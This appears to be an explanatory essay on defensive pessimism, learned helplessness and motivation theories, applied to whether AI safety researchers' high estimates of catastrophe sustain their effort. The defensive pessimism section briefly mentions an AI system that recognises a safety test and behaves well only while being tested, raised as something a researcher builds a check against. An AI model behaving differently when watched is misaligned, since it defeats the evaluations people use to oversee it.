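# Defensive pessimism, learned helplessness and whether expecting failure sustains effort

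## What it means to expect failure, and why AI safety raises the question

To expect failure is to think that the result one is working toward will probably not happen. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how this expectation affects effort, mostly in students, patients and laboratory animals, and the findings are mixed. Some people set low expectations despite past success, think through what could go wrong, and prepare better for it, which is called defensive pessimism. Other people, and animals, develop learned helplessness: they become passive after bad events they could not control, and stay passive when trying would help.

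AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Many people in the field think catastrophe is quite likely and spend their careers trying to prevent it. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about the danger, Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science there (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10% and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which Nanda called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite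 safety risk*.

Strictly speaking, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects success, because they think it is nine times as likely as failure. People who think the field will *probably* fail are a smaller group, and estimating its size requires surveys.

### What people in and around the field estimate

P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Individual estimates run as high as 99.99%, the figure given by AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, recently said 10% to 20%, and said that anyone who offers such a number is reporting a gut feeling.

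The most direct evidence on leaders of the field comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people prominent in work on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees who agreed to publication gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. About a quarter said 50% or more, and nine said 70% or more. So even in this group, only a minority expected failure, though the view was not rare. The wording also matters because the question combined extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought a disempowered humanity might still have a good future.

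The organizers had invited these people because they work on such risks, and hardly anyone takes up that work without first concluding that the risks are large. Other samples of concerned people look similar. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before the event began.

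AI researchers in general are much less worried. The same paper compares the Harvard audience with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who answered a nearly identical question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Different respondents got different versions of the question, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* every version produced a median of 5% or 10%.

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026. The institute surveyed its standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median forecast for the period to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.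 These figures are not directly comparable with the Summit's, because the question includes catastrophes short of extinction but excludes futures in which people survive but lose control.

Experts give higher probabilities when asked about outcomes far less severe than doom. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, meaning roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10%.

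In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named an existential risk. This does not contradict a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a person can give extinction that chance and still worry more about something more likely.

### Four beliefs that go under one name

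The probabilities above all estimate how likely a bad result is. "Expecting failure" can mean at least three other things, and they affect effort differently.

In psychology, *outcome expectancy* is a person's estimate of how likely a desired result is. If the desired result is that AI causes no catastrophe, outcome expectancy is one minus p(doom). People can hold a separate belief about their *marginal effect*, which is how much their own work changes that probability. *Controllability*, or contingency, is whether the result depends on what one does. For a whole field, the despairing belief is that nothing anyone does will change the result. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry out the actions a task requires, whatever their result.

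Take two researchers. The first thinks there is a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that her career will add 0.01 percentage points to it, making 10.01%. The second thinks the chance is 90%, and that his career will add nothing, perhaps because someone equally good would do the same work if he left. She is far more pessimistic than he is. Yet if the only reason to work is what the work achieves, she has a reason and he has none. The benefit she can expect is a difference:

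expected benefit = (probability of success if I work − probability of success if I do not) × value of success

Outcome expectancy is the first probability, and marginal effect is the gap between the two. The gap can be wide or narrow at almost any level of expectancy, but it cannot exceed the first probability. A person who puts success at 0.001% even with her help therefore cannot consistently believe that she adds 0.01 percentage points. At 10%, the limit is a thousand times larger than the effect the first researcher claims for herself, so it does not rule out her claim.

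People in the field do reason this way. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term, than better mathematical foundations. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives the argument for joining anyway, which is that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, the first researcher's 0.01-point reduction would save more than 800,000.

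It is unclear whether one person's career would lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures careers in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, and estimates that one additional person averts 49, or 0.0049 percentage points. The post describes its model as extremely naive. The model assumes a risk above 20%, and its result depends heavily on the current size of the workforce. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* notes that nobody has measured how much safety research helps. Depending on one assumption, the whole field of about 1,100 researchers might lower the risk by 3 percentage points or by 0.03. Divided equally, the higher figure is less than 0.003 points per researcher. A newcomer would add even less than that because, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Expected ethical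 value of a career in AI safety*, 500 researchers would probably achieve well over half of what 1,000 could. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* also objected that the calculation left out the chance that safety research does net harm, which could make the number negative.

Pessimism about the outcome can even raise a researcher's estimate of her work's marginal effect. The calculator in that post assumes that each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of the existing risk, so a doubling removes one percentage point if the risk is 20% and four if it is 80%.

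In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in the opposite direction, about the value of success. If risk is high now and stays high, surviving this century is worth less because something else will probably destroy humanity soon after. At a constant risk of 20% per century, those who survive this century can expect about four more, compared with 99 at a risk of 1%. The argument is much weaker against someone who thinks the next few decades are exceptionally dangerous and that safety would follow, which is roughly the view of many people in AI safety.

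The belief that an outcome is controllable is also separate from the other beliefs. A person could be 90% confident of a good outcome and think that nobody has any influence over it, because AI systems will simply turn out to be harmless. Another might put the chance of success at 10% as things stand, and at 60% if the United States and China agreed to slow down. The second person is pessimistic about an outcome that she thinks people control. She may also think that her own marginal effect is tiny, because she has almost no influence over the two governments. A laboratory experiment with one animal and one lever has no such gap between collective and individual control, because only the animal acts. This difference is a reason to be careful when applying laboratory results to a field of a thousand people or more.

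Control over AI is also easy to confuse with control over the outcome. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Asked on a five-point scale whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, the safety researchers averaged 1.29, near the bottom, and academics averaged 2.93. But most of the safety researchers also wanted people to build human-surpassing AI "eventually, but not soon", which makes little sense if they think humanity has no say in the matter. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, and only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the results illustrate the distinction but cannot show how common it is to hold both views.

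A newcomer with low self-efficacy might believe that a good researcher adds 0.01 points but doubt that she will ever be one. A veteran might be sure of completing every experiment on the list but suspect that it is the wrong list. More training might help the newcomer, but it wouldn't help the veteran. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan yet for superintelligence resembles the veteran's worry, because it concerns a missing method and someone with complete confidence in their own skill could make it.

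Surveys of p(doom) don't measure these three beliefs. The Summit organizers came closest when they asked 58 attendees which areas most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which placed tenth of 14 options, behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. This is some evidence of where leaders of the field think extra work does the most good, but not of what any of them thinks of their own contribution.

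### Three parts of effort

Whether people start, how hard they work (intensity), and how long they persist are separate measures of effort, and expecting failure could affect each differently. Low odds of success might keep most people from entering a field but lead the few who do enter to work harder than they otherwise would. Low odds might also lead people to work intensely for two years and then leave.

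Any one experiment can show only part of how expecting failure affects effort. A student who expects to fail a compulsory exam still has to sit it, so a study of such students can measure how hard they prepare but shows little about whether they would have volunteered. An hour-long experiment cannot show what happens to effort over several years. Both limits matter for AI safety, because researchers choose to enter the field and then work for years without a final mark.

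People can also fail to start for reasons unrelated to their odds of success. Gowers describes having avoided reading about extinction risk because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow if he were convinced. Someone who came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years would feel bound to do something about it. The obstacle here was a possible duty to act, rather than a belief that acting would be pointless.

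Whether someone has persisted depends on what they were persisting at. Coxon left a company but kept warning about the danger, which would count as quitting in a study of resignations but not in a study of commitment to the cause. Others keep doing the work but change their aim, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in a post about "death with dignity". Surveys of strain among people in the field provide evidence mainly about persistence, and much less about why people join.

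The existence of hard-working pessimists does not prove that pessimism does no damage, because a survey of people now in the field reaches only those who started and have not stopped. It leaves out people who looked at the odds and chose another career, and people who burned out.

### Pessimism as a temperament

Expecting things to go badly in general is different from being pessimistic about a particular task. Psychologists measure general pessimism with questionnaires such as the Life Orientation Test, which asks how far people agree with statements about their expectations of life as a whole. A cheerful person can still be very pessimistic about a particular task. Gowers had for years worried about climate change but hardly at all about AI, which a gloomy disposition would not explain by itself.

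Estimates of AI risk seem to follow partly from beliefs about AI. At the Summit, people who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risks, though the correlation between the expected date and the risk was weak (−0.25). In Field's survey, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Temperament may still play a part, since a gloomy person might find the arguments easier to believe, and the Summit organizers did not ask about it. But if a psychologist finds that people with a pessimistic disposition give up sooner, that result does not necessarily apply to a cheerful researcher who has read the arguments and estimates the risk at 50%.

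## How the odds of success affect how hard people try

Most theories of motivation start from a person's estimate of success at a particular task, so they are more directly relevant to a researcher's p(doom) than to her temperament. They generally predict that people stop trying once they are sure they will fail. Their predictions differ when success is unlikely but still possible, which is how the pessimists in AI safety see their own work.

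### Atkinson's formula

In 1957 the psychologist John Atkinson proposed that three things multiply together to determine how strongly a task attracts someone. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, called them motive, expectancy and incentive. The motive is a stable trait: how much satisfaction a person gets from achievement in general. Expectancy is the person's own probability, P, that an attempt will succeed. The incentive is how attractive success at this task would be, and Atkinson assumed that it equals exactly 1 − P, because people take more pride in doing something hard. The result is

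pull toward the task = motive × P × (1 − P)

With the motive set at 1, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of success (P) | Incentive (1 − P) | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The pull is strongest at even odds. If a task gets harder than that, the extra pride no longer makes up for the lower chance of earning it. When success is unlikely, the incentive is already close to its maximum of 1, so the pull shrinks almost in proportion to the chance of success. Someone who sees a 1% chance of success feels about a ninth of the pull of someone who sees a 10% chance. The curve is also symmetrical, so by this formula a researcher who is 90% sure that AI will go well feels no more pull than one who is 90% sure it will go badly.

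Atkinson added a second motive, fear of failure. Failing at something easy is more humiliating than failing at something hard, so he set the sting of failure at −P. Multiplied by the chance of failing, that produces the same curve upside down, and the two combine into

net pull = (achievement motive − fear of failure) × P × (1 − P)

For people who fear failure more than they want success, every task is unattractive, and one with even odds is the least attractive. If they have to choose a task, they should prefer one they can hardly fail or one they can hardly succeed at, since nobody blames them for failing at something nearly impossible. David McClelland observed this pattern in five-year-olds playing ring toss. Children with a weak achievement motive more often stood right beside the peg or so far away that they had almost no chance, while children with a strong one tended to throw from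 a modest distance. Fear of failure might also explain why someone takes up a hopeless cause, though a ring-toss game is weak evidence about how people choose careers.

People who cannot choose their task should try hardest at even odds, whether their desire to succeed or their fear of failure is stronger, because even a fearful person can then avoid failing only by succeeding. Atkinson tested this by offering female college students a modest cash prize for doing well at two 20-minute tasks. He varied the odds by telling each woman how many people she was competing against and how many prizes there were. Women with strong and weak achievement motives both performed better at intermediate odds than at the extremes, but those with the strong motive did best when their stated chance was about one in three. Atkinson suggested that people with a strong achievement motive overestimate their chances,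 so one in three feels to them like one in two. He had some earlier evidence for this, but he added the assumption after seeing the results.

The formula also implies that someone who starts out 80% confident and then fails should become *more* motivated, because their estimate is falling toward 50%. Someone who starts below 50% should lose motivation from the first failure. By the same logic, an AI safety researcher who joined as an optimist would work harder for a while as the outlook worsened, while one who joined believing the odds of success were 20% would lose motivation with each piece of bad news.

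Atkinson's model covers only the pride people take in achievement. He described an ideal case in which a person has no other reason to act, and noted that other motives, such as wanting approval, can add to the total motivation. The assumption that incentive equals 1 − P, where P is the probability of success, also fits AI safety badly. A researcher might well be prouder of preventing extinction if success had been unlikely, but the survival of eight billion people is worth the same whatever the odds.

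### Letting the stakes vary

Expectancy-value theories still multiply expectancy by value, but they don't tie value to the odds of success. In Victor Vroom's 1964 theory of work motivation, a worker's effort depends on whether she expects effort to produce good performance and performance to bring rewards, and on how much she wants those rewards. Jacquelynne Eccles and Allan Wigfield's theory of why schoolchildren choose some subjects over others divides value into interest, usefulness, importance to the child's sense of who she is, and cost, which counts against the rest. In *Subjective probability and decision under uncertainty*, Feather compared five models of this general type, including Atkinson's, and singled out their disagreement over whether value is independent of probability as the one that experiments could settle.

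At least outside contests of skill, some later data count against Atkinson's assumption that people value success more when it is less likely. In *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) asked students how likely a personal wish was to come true and how much it mattered to them. The two ratings were positively correlated, at 0.24 in one experiment and 0.29 in another, whereas Atkinson's assumption implies a negative correlation.

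When value can vary freely, large stakes can make up for poor odds. Suppose a programmer is choosing between a commercial project with a 50% chance of a result she values at 100, and a safety project with a 1% chance of a result she values at 10,000. Expectancy-value theory multiplies the odds by the value, which gives 50 for the commercial project and 100 for the safety project, so she should prefer safety. But Atkinson's formula gives 0.25 and 0.0099, which makes the commercial project about 25 times as attractive. Gowers' argument for mathematicians moving into AI safety has the expectancy-value form.

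The calculation is easy to get wrong, however, because P in these theories is the chance that *trying* brings success. A child who never throws the ring cannot score, so her chance of success when she throws equals the difference she makes by trying. In AI safety the two can differ greatly, and the calculation should use the marginal effect, which was 0.01 percentage points for the first researcher in the earlier example. To match the commercial project, she would have to value success at 500,000, or 5,000 times as much as the commercial result. Many people would say that human survival is worth far more than that. The theories don't settle whether they would also *feel* 5,000 times more motivated in their daily work, since value in these theories is whatever the person experiences it as.

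The kind of goal may also matter. *Expectancy x value effects* (Shah and Higgins, 1997) distinguishes goals that people see as aspirations from those they see as responsibilities, which bring security when met. In four studies, the combined effect of expectancy and value on commitment was stronger for aspirations than for responsibilities. People committed to a responsibility tend to do what they think is necessary, and a low chance of success weakens their commitment less. Preventing a catastrophe is easy to see as a responsibility, and Gowers' fear of what he would be obliged to do if the arguments convinced him suggests that he saw it this way. The studies were about achievement goals, so extending them to AI safety is a guess. If the guess is right, a researcher who thinks of her work as a duty might try almost as hard with a 10% chance of success as with a 60% chance.

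### Effort rises with difficulty, then collapses

Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory relates effort to the difficulty of a task. Gendolla, Wright and Richter (2019), in *Advancing Issues in Motivation Intensity Research*, trace the theory to the idea that people conserve energy. People spend only as much effort as a task requires, and very little if the task is impossible or requires more effort than it is worth. Effort should therefore rise as a task gets harder, up to a limit, and then drop sharply.

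The value of success sets a limit on how much effort a person is willing to make, which Brehm called *potential motivation*. Below that limit, value has no effect on effort. Gendolla and colleagues give the example of someone who can lift a weight and is willing to do it for $10. Offering $30 will not make that person lift harder, because the weight is the same. If the weight is too heavy to move, no sum will produce much effort.

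Brehm and Atkinson disagree about how hard people will try at a task that is very hard but still possible and worth doing. Atkinson's formula predicts less effort than for a task with even odds of success, while Brehm's theory predicts the most effort.

Testing the theory requires a measure of effort. People's reports of their own effort can be unreliable because they may want to look good or may not know how hard they are trying, and performance also depends on ability and strategy. Researchers in this tradition therefore measure the heart's response, preferably through the *pre-ejection period*, the interval between the electrical excitation of the left ventricle and the opening of the aortic valve. It lasts about 100 milliseconds at rest and gets shorter as the nervous system makes the heart contract more forcefully. Many studies use systolic blood pressure, which is easier to interpret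 than heart rate but less specific than the pre-ejection period because it also depends on resistance in the blood vessels. In a typical session, a participant sits quietly for about ten minutes while the experimenters record a baseline, then works on a mental task for about five. The change from baseline is the measure of effort.

In Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla's *Task difficulty effects on cardiac activity* (2008), 64 participants worked on a memory task with four levels of difficulty. Cardiac effort rose over the first three levels but was low at the fourth, where success was impossible. Earlier experiments had found the same rise and fall in blood pressure alone.

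Critics have worried that studies in this area are too small. To address this, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *A well-powered test of task difficulty effects on cardiovascular indicators*, gave 114 young adults either an easy or a difficult memory task. The difficult task produced stronger responses in the pre-ejection period, blood pressure and heart rate. This is good evidence that effort rises with difficulty, but the experiment did not include an impossible task, so it could not test whether effort then collapses. The wider literature mostly agrees with the theory, according to *Three Decades of Research on Motivational Intensity Theory*, a review by Richter, Gendolla and Wright (2016) that also discusses findings that do not fit.

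Gendolla and colleagues describe experiments that used music, videos or memories to make people sad or happy before a mental task. The sad participants judged the task to be more demanding, and their blood pressure rose more as they worked. The effect disappeared when participants had reason to doubt that they could judge the task by their mood. So feeling gloomy can increase effort on a manageable task by making it look harder, but by the same logic it should make people give up sooner on a task already near their limit.

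How this applies to AI safety depends on why someone thinks the odds are low, because poor odds don't always mean a task is difficult. A lottery ticket has terrible odds but takes almost no effort to buy. In the memory experiments, a harder task lowers the chance of success, and trying harder raises it again. A researcher who is pessimistic because alignment is technically hard is in a similar position, and Brehm's theory predicts that she will work hard unless she decides alignment is impossible. Another researcher might be equally pessimistic because he expects companies to race ahead whatever he discovers. More research effort would not improve those odds, so according to the theory, he has no reason to try harder.

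Gendolla and colleagues argue that when people do not know how hard a task is, their effort follows potential motivation, meaning they work as hard as the result seems to justify. Alignment looks like such a case if Hubinger is right that there is no plan yet for a superintelligence. Someone who believes that everyone's life is at stake would then work extremely hard, and the exact odds would matter little as long as success seemed possible.

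But the experiments cannot show how low the odds must be before success *seems* impossible. Effort collapsed on tasks that really were impossible, which is different from having a 5% chance of success. The experiments also measured only the intensity of effort over about five minutes, not persistence.

### When people give up, and what happens to them

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier tried to explain when people stop trying. In their model, known as control theory, pursuing a goal works as a feedback loop, like a thermostat. People compare where they are with where they want to be and act to close the gap. When something gets in the way, they pause and ask whether they can still close it. If they think so, they try again, often harder. If they doubt it enough, they withdraw, and if they can't leave, they may withdraw mentally while going through the motions.

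Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, quote an early statement of the idea, in which the impulse to withdraw may come when a person's expectancy is "sufficiently unfavourable". This gives no figure for the turning point, which presumably differs from person to person. But the model still predicts something different from Atkinson's smooth curve. If two colleagues' estimates of their chances are close but fall on either side of the turning point, one could try harder while the other resigns. Averaging their effort would hide this difference.

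Giving up is not necessarily bad for a person. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues distinguish the ability to let go of an unattainable goal (*disengagement*) from the ability to take up a new one (*reengagement*). *Individual differences in goal adjustment* describes Wrosch's view that letting go spares people further failure and frees their resources for other things, while a new goal gives life meaning.

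Riddell and colleagues combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. People who let go of goals more readily reported less stress (a correlation of −0.25), less anxiety (−0.21) and less depression (−0.14), but not greater well-being (close to zero). They also made slightly less progress on their goals. People who took up new goals more readily reported greater well-being (0.26), more purpose in life (0.29) and less depression (−0.24). Letting go of goals seems to reduce distress, while greater well-being and purpose seem to come from having something else to work toward.

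These correlations are weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. Most of the studies of letting go of goals and taking up new ones used a questionnaire about how people generally respond to blocked goals, and only about 36% of all the studies were longitudinal or experimental. Depression may make it hard to take up a new goal, rather than the other way around. Riddell and colleagues also found signs of publication bias and large differences between studies, and rated the overall quality of the evidence as low to moderate.

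The same review looked at what leads people to give up. One of the clearer predictors was an *action crisis*, which means being torn between carrying on and quitting as setbacks pile up (0.36). Feeling powerless, or doubting that one's actions make any difference, was a surprisingly poor predictor. Its correlation with disengagement was 0.09, with an uncertainty range of −0.15 to 0.33, so the six studies neither establish a link nor rule out a fairly strong one.

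People quit more easily when they have an alternative. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on disengagement, describes an experiment in which Lisa Aspinwall and Linda Richter gave people anagrams that had no solution. Participants who were high in optimism and in their sense of mastery gave up faster when another task was available. Their confidence about life in general may have made it easier for them to move on.

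An AI safety researcher who loses faith in one method can switch to another, or to policy work. Riddell and colleagues count both finding a new route to the same larger goal and scaling that goal back as forms of reengagement. Yudkowsky proposed a new aim, progress in the log odds of survival. Abandoning the larger goal of preventing a catastrophe is harder. Most people who give up on a career or a marriage can find another, but someone who expects extinction within twenty years also expects it to destroy whatever she takes up instead.

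The benefits in these studies go to the person who gives up the goal. A researcher who quits may sleep better, but if her work was lowering the risk, everyone else is slightly worse off. She also can't learn from data on stress and depression whether her goal is unattainable.

### Comparing the wish with the obstacles

People can know that their chances are poor and still act as if they didn't. In her work on *mental contrasting*, Gabriele Oettingen studies what makes people act on that knowledge.

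Oettingen and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely a wish was to come true, then to list four good things about the wished-for future and four obstacles in the present. One group then did mental contrasting, which meant imagining the future and the obstacles in turn, in detail, beginning with the future. Another group imagined only the good future, and another only the obstacles. The table shows how closely commitment followed expectations in each group. A correlation near zero means that optimists and pessimists were about equally committed.

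| Participants | Wish | Measure of commitment | Contrasting | Future only | Obstacles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 female students | Solving a problem with another person | Number of plans made | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 95 female students | Studying abroad | Expected disappointment if it never happened, two weeks later | 0.46 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| 168 female students | Solving a problem with another person | How soon they acted, reported two weeks later | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
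| 90 male vocational students | Getting better at mathematics | Effort as rated by teachers, two weeks later | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.06 |

The order in which people imagined the future and the obstacles mattered. In the third experiment, an additional group imagined the obstacles first and the good future afterward, and their expectations had no significant effect on how soon they acted. Oettingen and colleagues think people have to picture the future first to see the present as standing in its way. In their view, people only then ask themselves whether they can get past it, and they answer based on their expectations.

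The theory predicts that mental contrasting makes optimists try harder and pessimists try less. The most striking example comes from an experiment in which teachers rated students' effort, where the exercise mainly reduced effort among pessimists. Students with low expectations who did the exercise worked much less than other pessimistic students, but those with high expectations who did it didn't work significantly harder than hopeful students in the other groups.

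The discouraging effect is less reliable than the example suggests. Across the four experiments, pessimists who did the contrasting exercise scored significantly lower than other pessimists on only three of eight measures of commitment. A replication gives stronger reason for doubt. According to the record for *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit* in FORRT's index of replication studies, Milyavskaya and colleagues repeated a 2012 mental contrasting experiment in 2026. Among people with low expectations, they found no significant difference between those who did the exercise and those who did an irrelevant one (p = 0.34). So there is rather little evidence that mental contrasting makes pessimists less committed, though there is some that it strengthens commitment when the odds look good.

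Outside these exercises, low expectations tend to go with low effort. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The motivating function of thinking about the future*, followed graduates looking for work, students with a crush on someone, students facing an exam, and hip replacement patients. In all four groups, those who judged success likely tried harder and did better, over up to two years. Those who merely had pleasant fantasies about success did worse. The studies lasted much longer than any laboratory session, but nobody assigned the participants their expectations. A graduate who expects to find a job may have better qualifications, and may try harder because employers keep inviting her to interviews.

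Someone in AI safety who reads constantly about what could go wrong and seldom pictures things going right resembles the participants who imagined only obstacles. Those participants made a moderate effort whatever they thought of their chances. Oettingen and colleagues suggested that schools could use this kind of thinking to keep students with poor records from dropping out, and recommended mental contrasting to help such students leave for something more promising. However, their participants had goals that depended a good deal on their own actions, such as better marks in mathematics, and a researcher hoping to prevent a catastrophe has much less control over the outcome.

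## Defensive pessimism: how planning for the worst helps anxious people perform

Participants in Oettingen's obstacles-only exercise stopped at picturing what stood in their way, whereas people who use defensive pessimism also decide what to do about it. Norem and Cantor (1986), in *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*, described the strategy as one for people who have usually done well at something, badly want to do well again, and are afraid they won't. Defensive pessimists usually do about as well as people who expect success, although expectancy-value theories imply that people with low expectations should try less and so do worse. In several experiments, defensive pessimists did worse when someone tried to make them more hopeful.

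### From anxiety to action

Defensive pessimism starts when a person is anxious about something she also wants. Her desire to succeed and her fear of failing can cancel each other out, as in Atkinson's formula, so she may do nothing. According to Norem and Cantor, setting a low expectation helps because it prepares her for failure, which then threatens her self-esteem less.

Norem (2008), in *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation*, gives the example of Sarah, who is anxious about travel and has a business trip coming up. Sarah expects the trip to go badly. She then imagines in detail the particular things that could go wrong, and each one suggests something she can do:

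| What Sarah imagines | What she does about it |
|---|---|
| Heavy traffic makes her late for the flight | Leaves early and takes a quieter route |
| The airline charges her for an overweight suitcase | Looks up the limit and weighs the case at home |
| Security staff stop her because of the liquids in her bag | Checks the rules online before packing |
| The flight is late, and there is no food on board | Packs snacks and something to read |
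| The airline loses the case with her suit and her presentation | Carries spares on board, or sends them ahead to the hotel |
| The hotel has no record of her booking | Calls to confirm it |

Finally, she works through the list. The detail is important because she can plan for a specific problem, such as losing the suitcase with her only suit in it, but not for a vague feeling that the trip will be a disaster. Norem compares this to research suggesting that people are more likely to achieve a large goal if they break it into small, specific actions.

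The strategy may also affect whether people start at all. Many people who are anxious about travel avoid it, even if that limits their careers. Norem cites a dissertation which found that socially anxious people who used defensive pessimism were less likely to avoid social situations than those who did not.

Defensive pessimism helps only with problems that a person can at least partly prevent or work around. Sarah can't control the traffic, but she can leave early. Some work in AI safety also suits this procedure. A researcher designing a test for dangerous behavior can imagine that the AI system recognizes the test and behaves well only during it, and then add a check for that. The procedure is harder to use on the fear that governments will fail to agree on a treaty, because one researcher can do very little about that.

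### Strategic optimism, rumination and catastrophizing

A strategic optimist going on the same trip would expect it to go well, pack, and think about something else. Strategic optimists prepare, but they avoid picturing the possible outcomes, good or bad. They also aren't anxious to begin with, so Norem thinks comparing them with defensive pessimists can mislead. Defensive pessimists were anxious before they used the strategy, so it doesn't necessarily cause the greater stress and negative feeling they report. A fairer comparison is with equally anxious people who don't use the strategy, as in one of the long-term studies of students.

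Rumination and catastrophizing also involve a lot of negative thinking, but they don't lead to a plan. Someone who ruminates goes over the past again and again, as Sarah would if she kept reliving a flight she missed last year. In catastrophizing, worry about one event spreads to the person's whole life, so a lost suitcase comes to mean a failed presentation, a lost job and proof that she is useless. Defensive pessimists think about specific future events that could affect their goal. Norem suggests this helps explain why they do not seem to be at much risk of depression.

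The word *catastrophizing* is awkward in AI safety, where the subject really is a catastrophe. Thinking about human extinction doesn't count as catastrophizing just because extinction would be terrible. By Norem's description, defensive pessimism differs from catastrophizing in that the person's thoughts stay with particular events and lead to ways of preventing them. Someone who spends an evening thinking about how a company's safety test might fail, rather than about how hopeless everything is, could be practicing defensive pessimism.

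People can also respond to fear of failure by trying less, which psychologists call *self-handicapping*. A student who puts off revising until the last night can blame a bad mark on the late start instead of a lack of ability. Norem and Cantor argue that a self-handicapper cares more about protecting self-esteem than about succeeding, whereas a defensive pessimist cares too much about the result to risk it. In principle, one person might treat a high p(doom) as a reason to prepare, and another as an advance excuse for not trying.

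### How psychologists identify defensive pessimists

Norem and Cantor asked 1,027 psychology students to rate how true statements about academic work were of them, from 1 to 11. Four of the statements measured optimism and four measured pessimism, including one about expecting the worst despite knowing that one will probably do fine. Each student's score was the optimism total minus the pessimism total, so it could range from −40 to 40. The average was about 7, so the typical student leaned toward optimism.

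The researchers chose 34 defensive pessimists and 35 optimists from the two extremes. All of them had good grades and agreed that they had generally done well before, which ruled out realistic pessimists. The students then predicted how well they would do at anagrams compared with various peer groups, again on a scale from 1 to 11. The optimists' average prediction was about 7.5 and the defensive pessimists' about 6.7. The two groups' actual scores did not differ significantly.

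The midpoint of that scale is 6, so even the defensive pessimists expected to do slightly better than middling. They expected less than the optimists did, but on average they did not expect to fail. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe is far more pessimistic about her goal than these students were about their anagrams. The students were also predicting their own performance, while p(doom) is a forecast about the world. Defensive pessimism may therefore be a better description of how a researcher approaches her next experiment than of how she thinks about the fate of humanity.

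After the anagrams, Norem and Cantor gave everyone false results. Optimists who believed they had failed reported much less control over their performance than optimists who believed they had succeeded (3.05 against 5.00 on a seven-point scale). Among defensive pessimists, the gap was smaller and not significant (4.00 against 4.88). This fits the idea that defensive pessimists had prepared themselves for failure and needed an excuse less, although they were no happier about failing than the optimists.

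The strategy is not simply a matter of temperament. In the same group of students, using it for academic work correlated only 0.38 with using it in social situations. A newer questionnaire also separates the strategy's two parts, low expectations and *reflectivity*, which is the habit of thinking through what might happen. Ramírez-Maestre, Esteve and colleagues (2020), in *Psychometric characteristics and factorial structures of the Defensive Pessimism Questionnaire*, gave a Spanish version to 539 students in Málaga, along with the Life Orientation Test, which measures general optimism and pessimism. General pessimism correlated more strongly with low expectations (0.61) than with reflectivity (0.33).

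So a high total score can reflect a gloomy outlook, a habit of planning, or both. The two usually go together, but planning might help people even if expecting the worst does nothing for them or holds them back.

### Interrupting the strategy

To test whether defensive pessimism helps people perform, Norem, Cantor and others interrupted it by encouraging defensive pessimists, distracting them, giving them pleasant things to imagine, or putting them in a good mood. Performance should get worse if the strategy helps, and stay the same or improve if low expectations and negative thinking are only symptoms of gloom.

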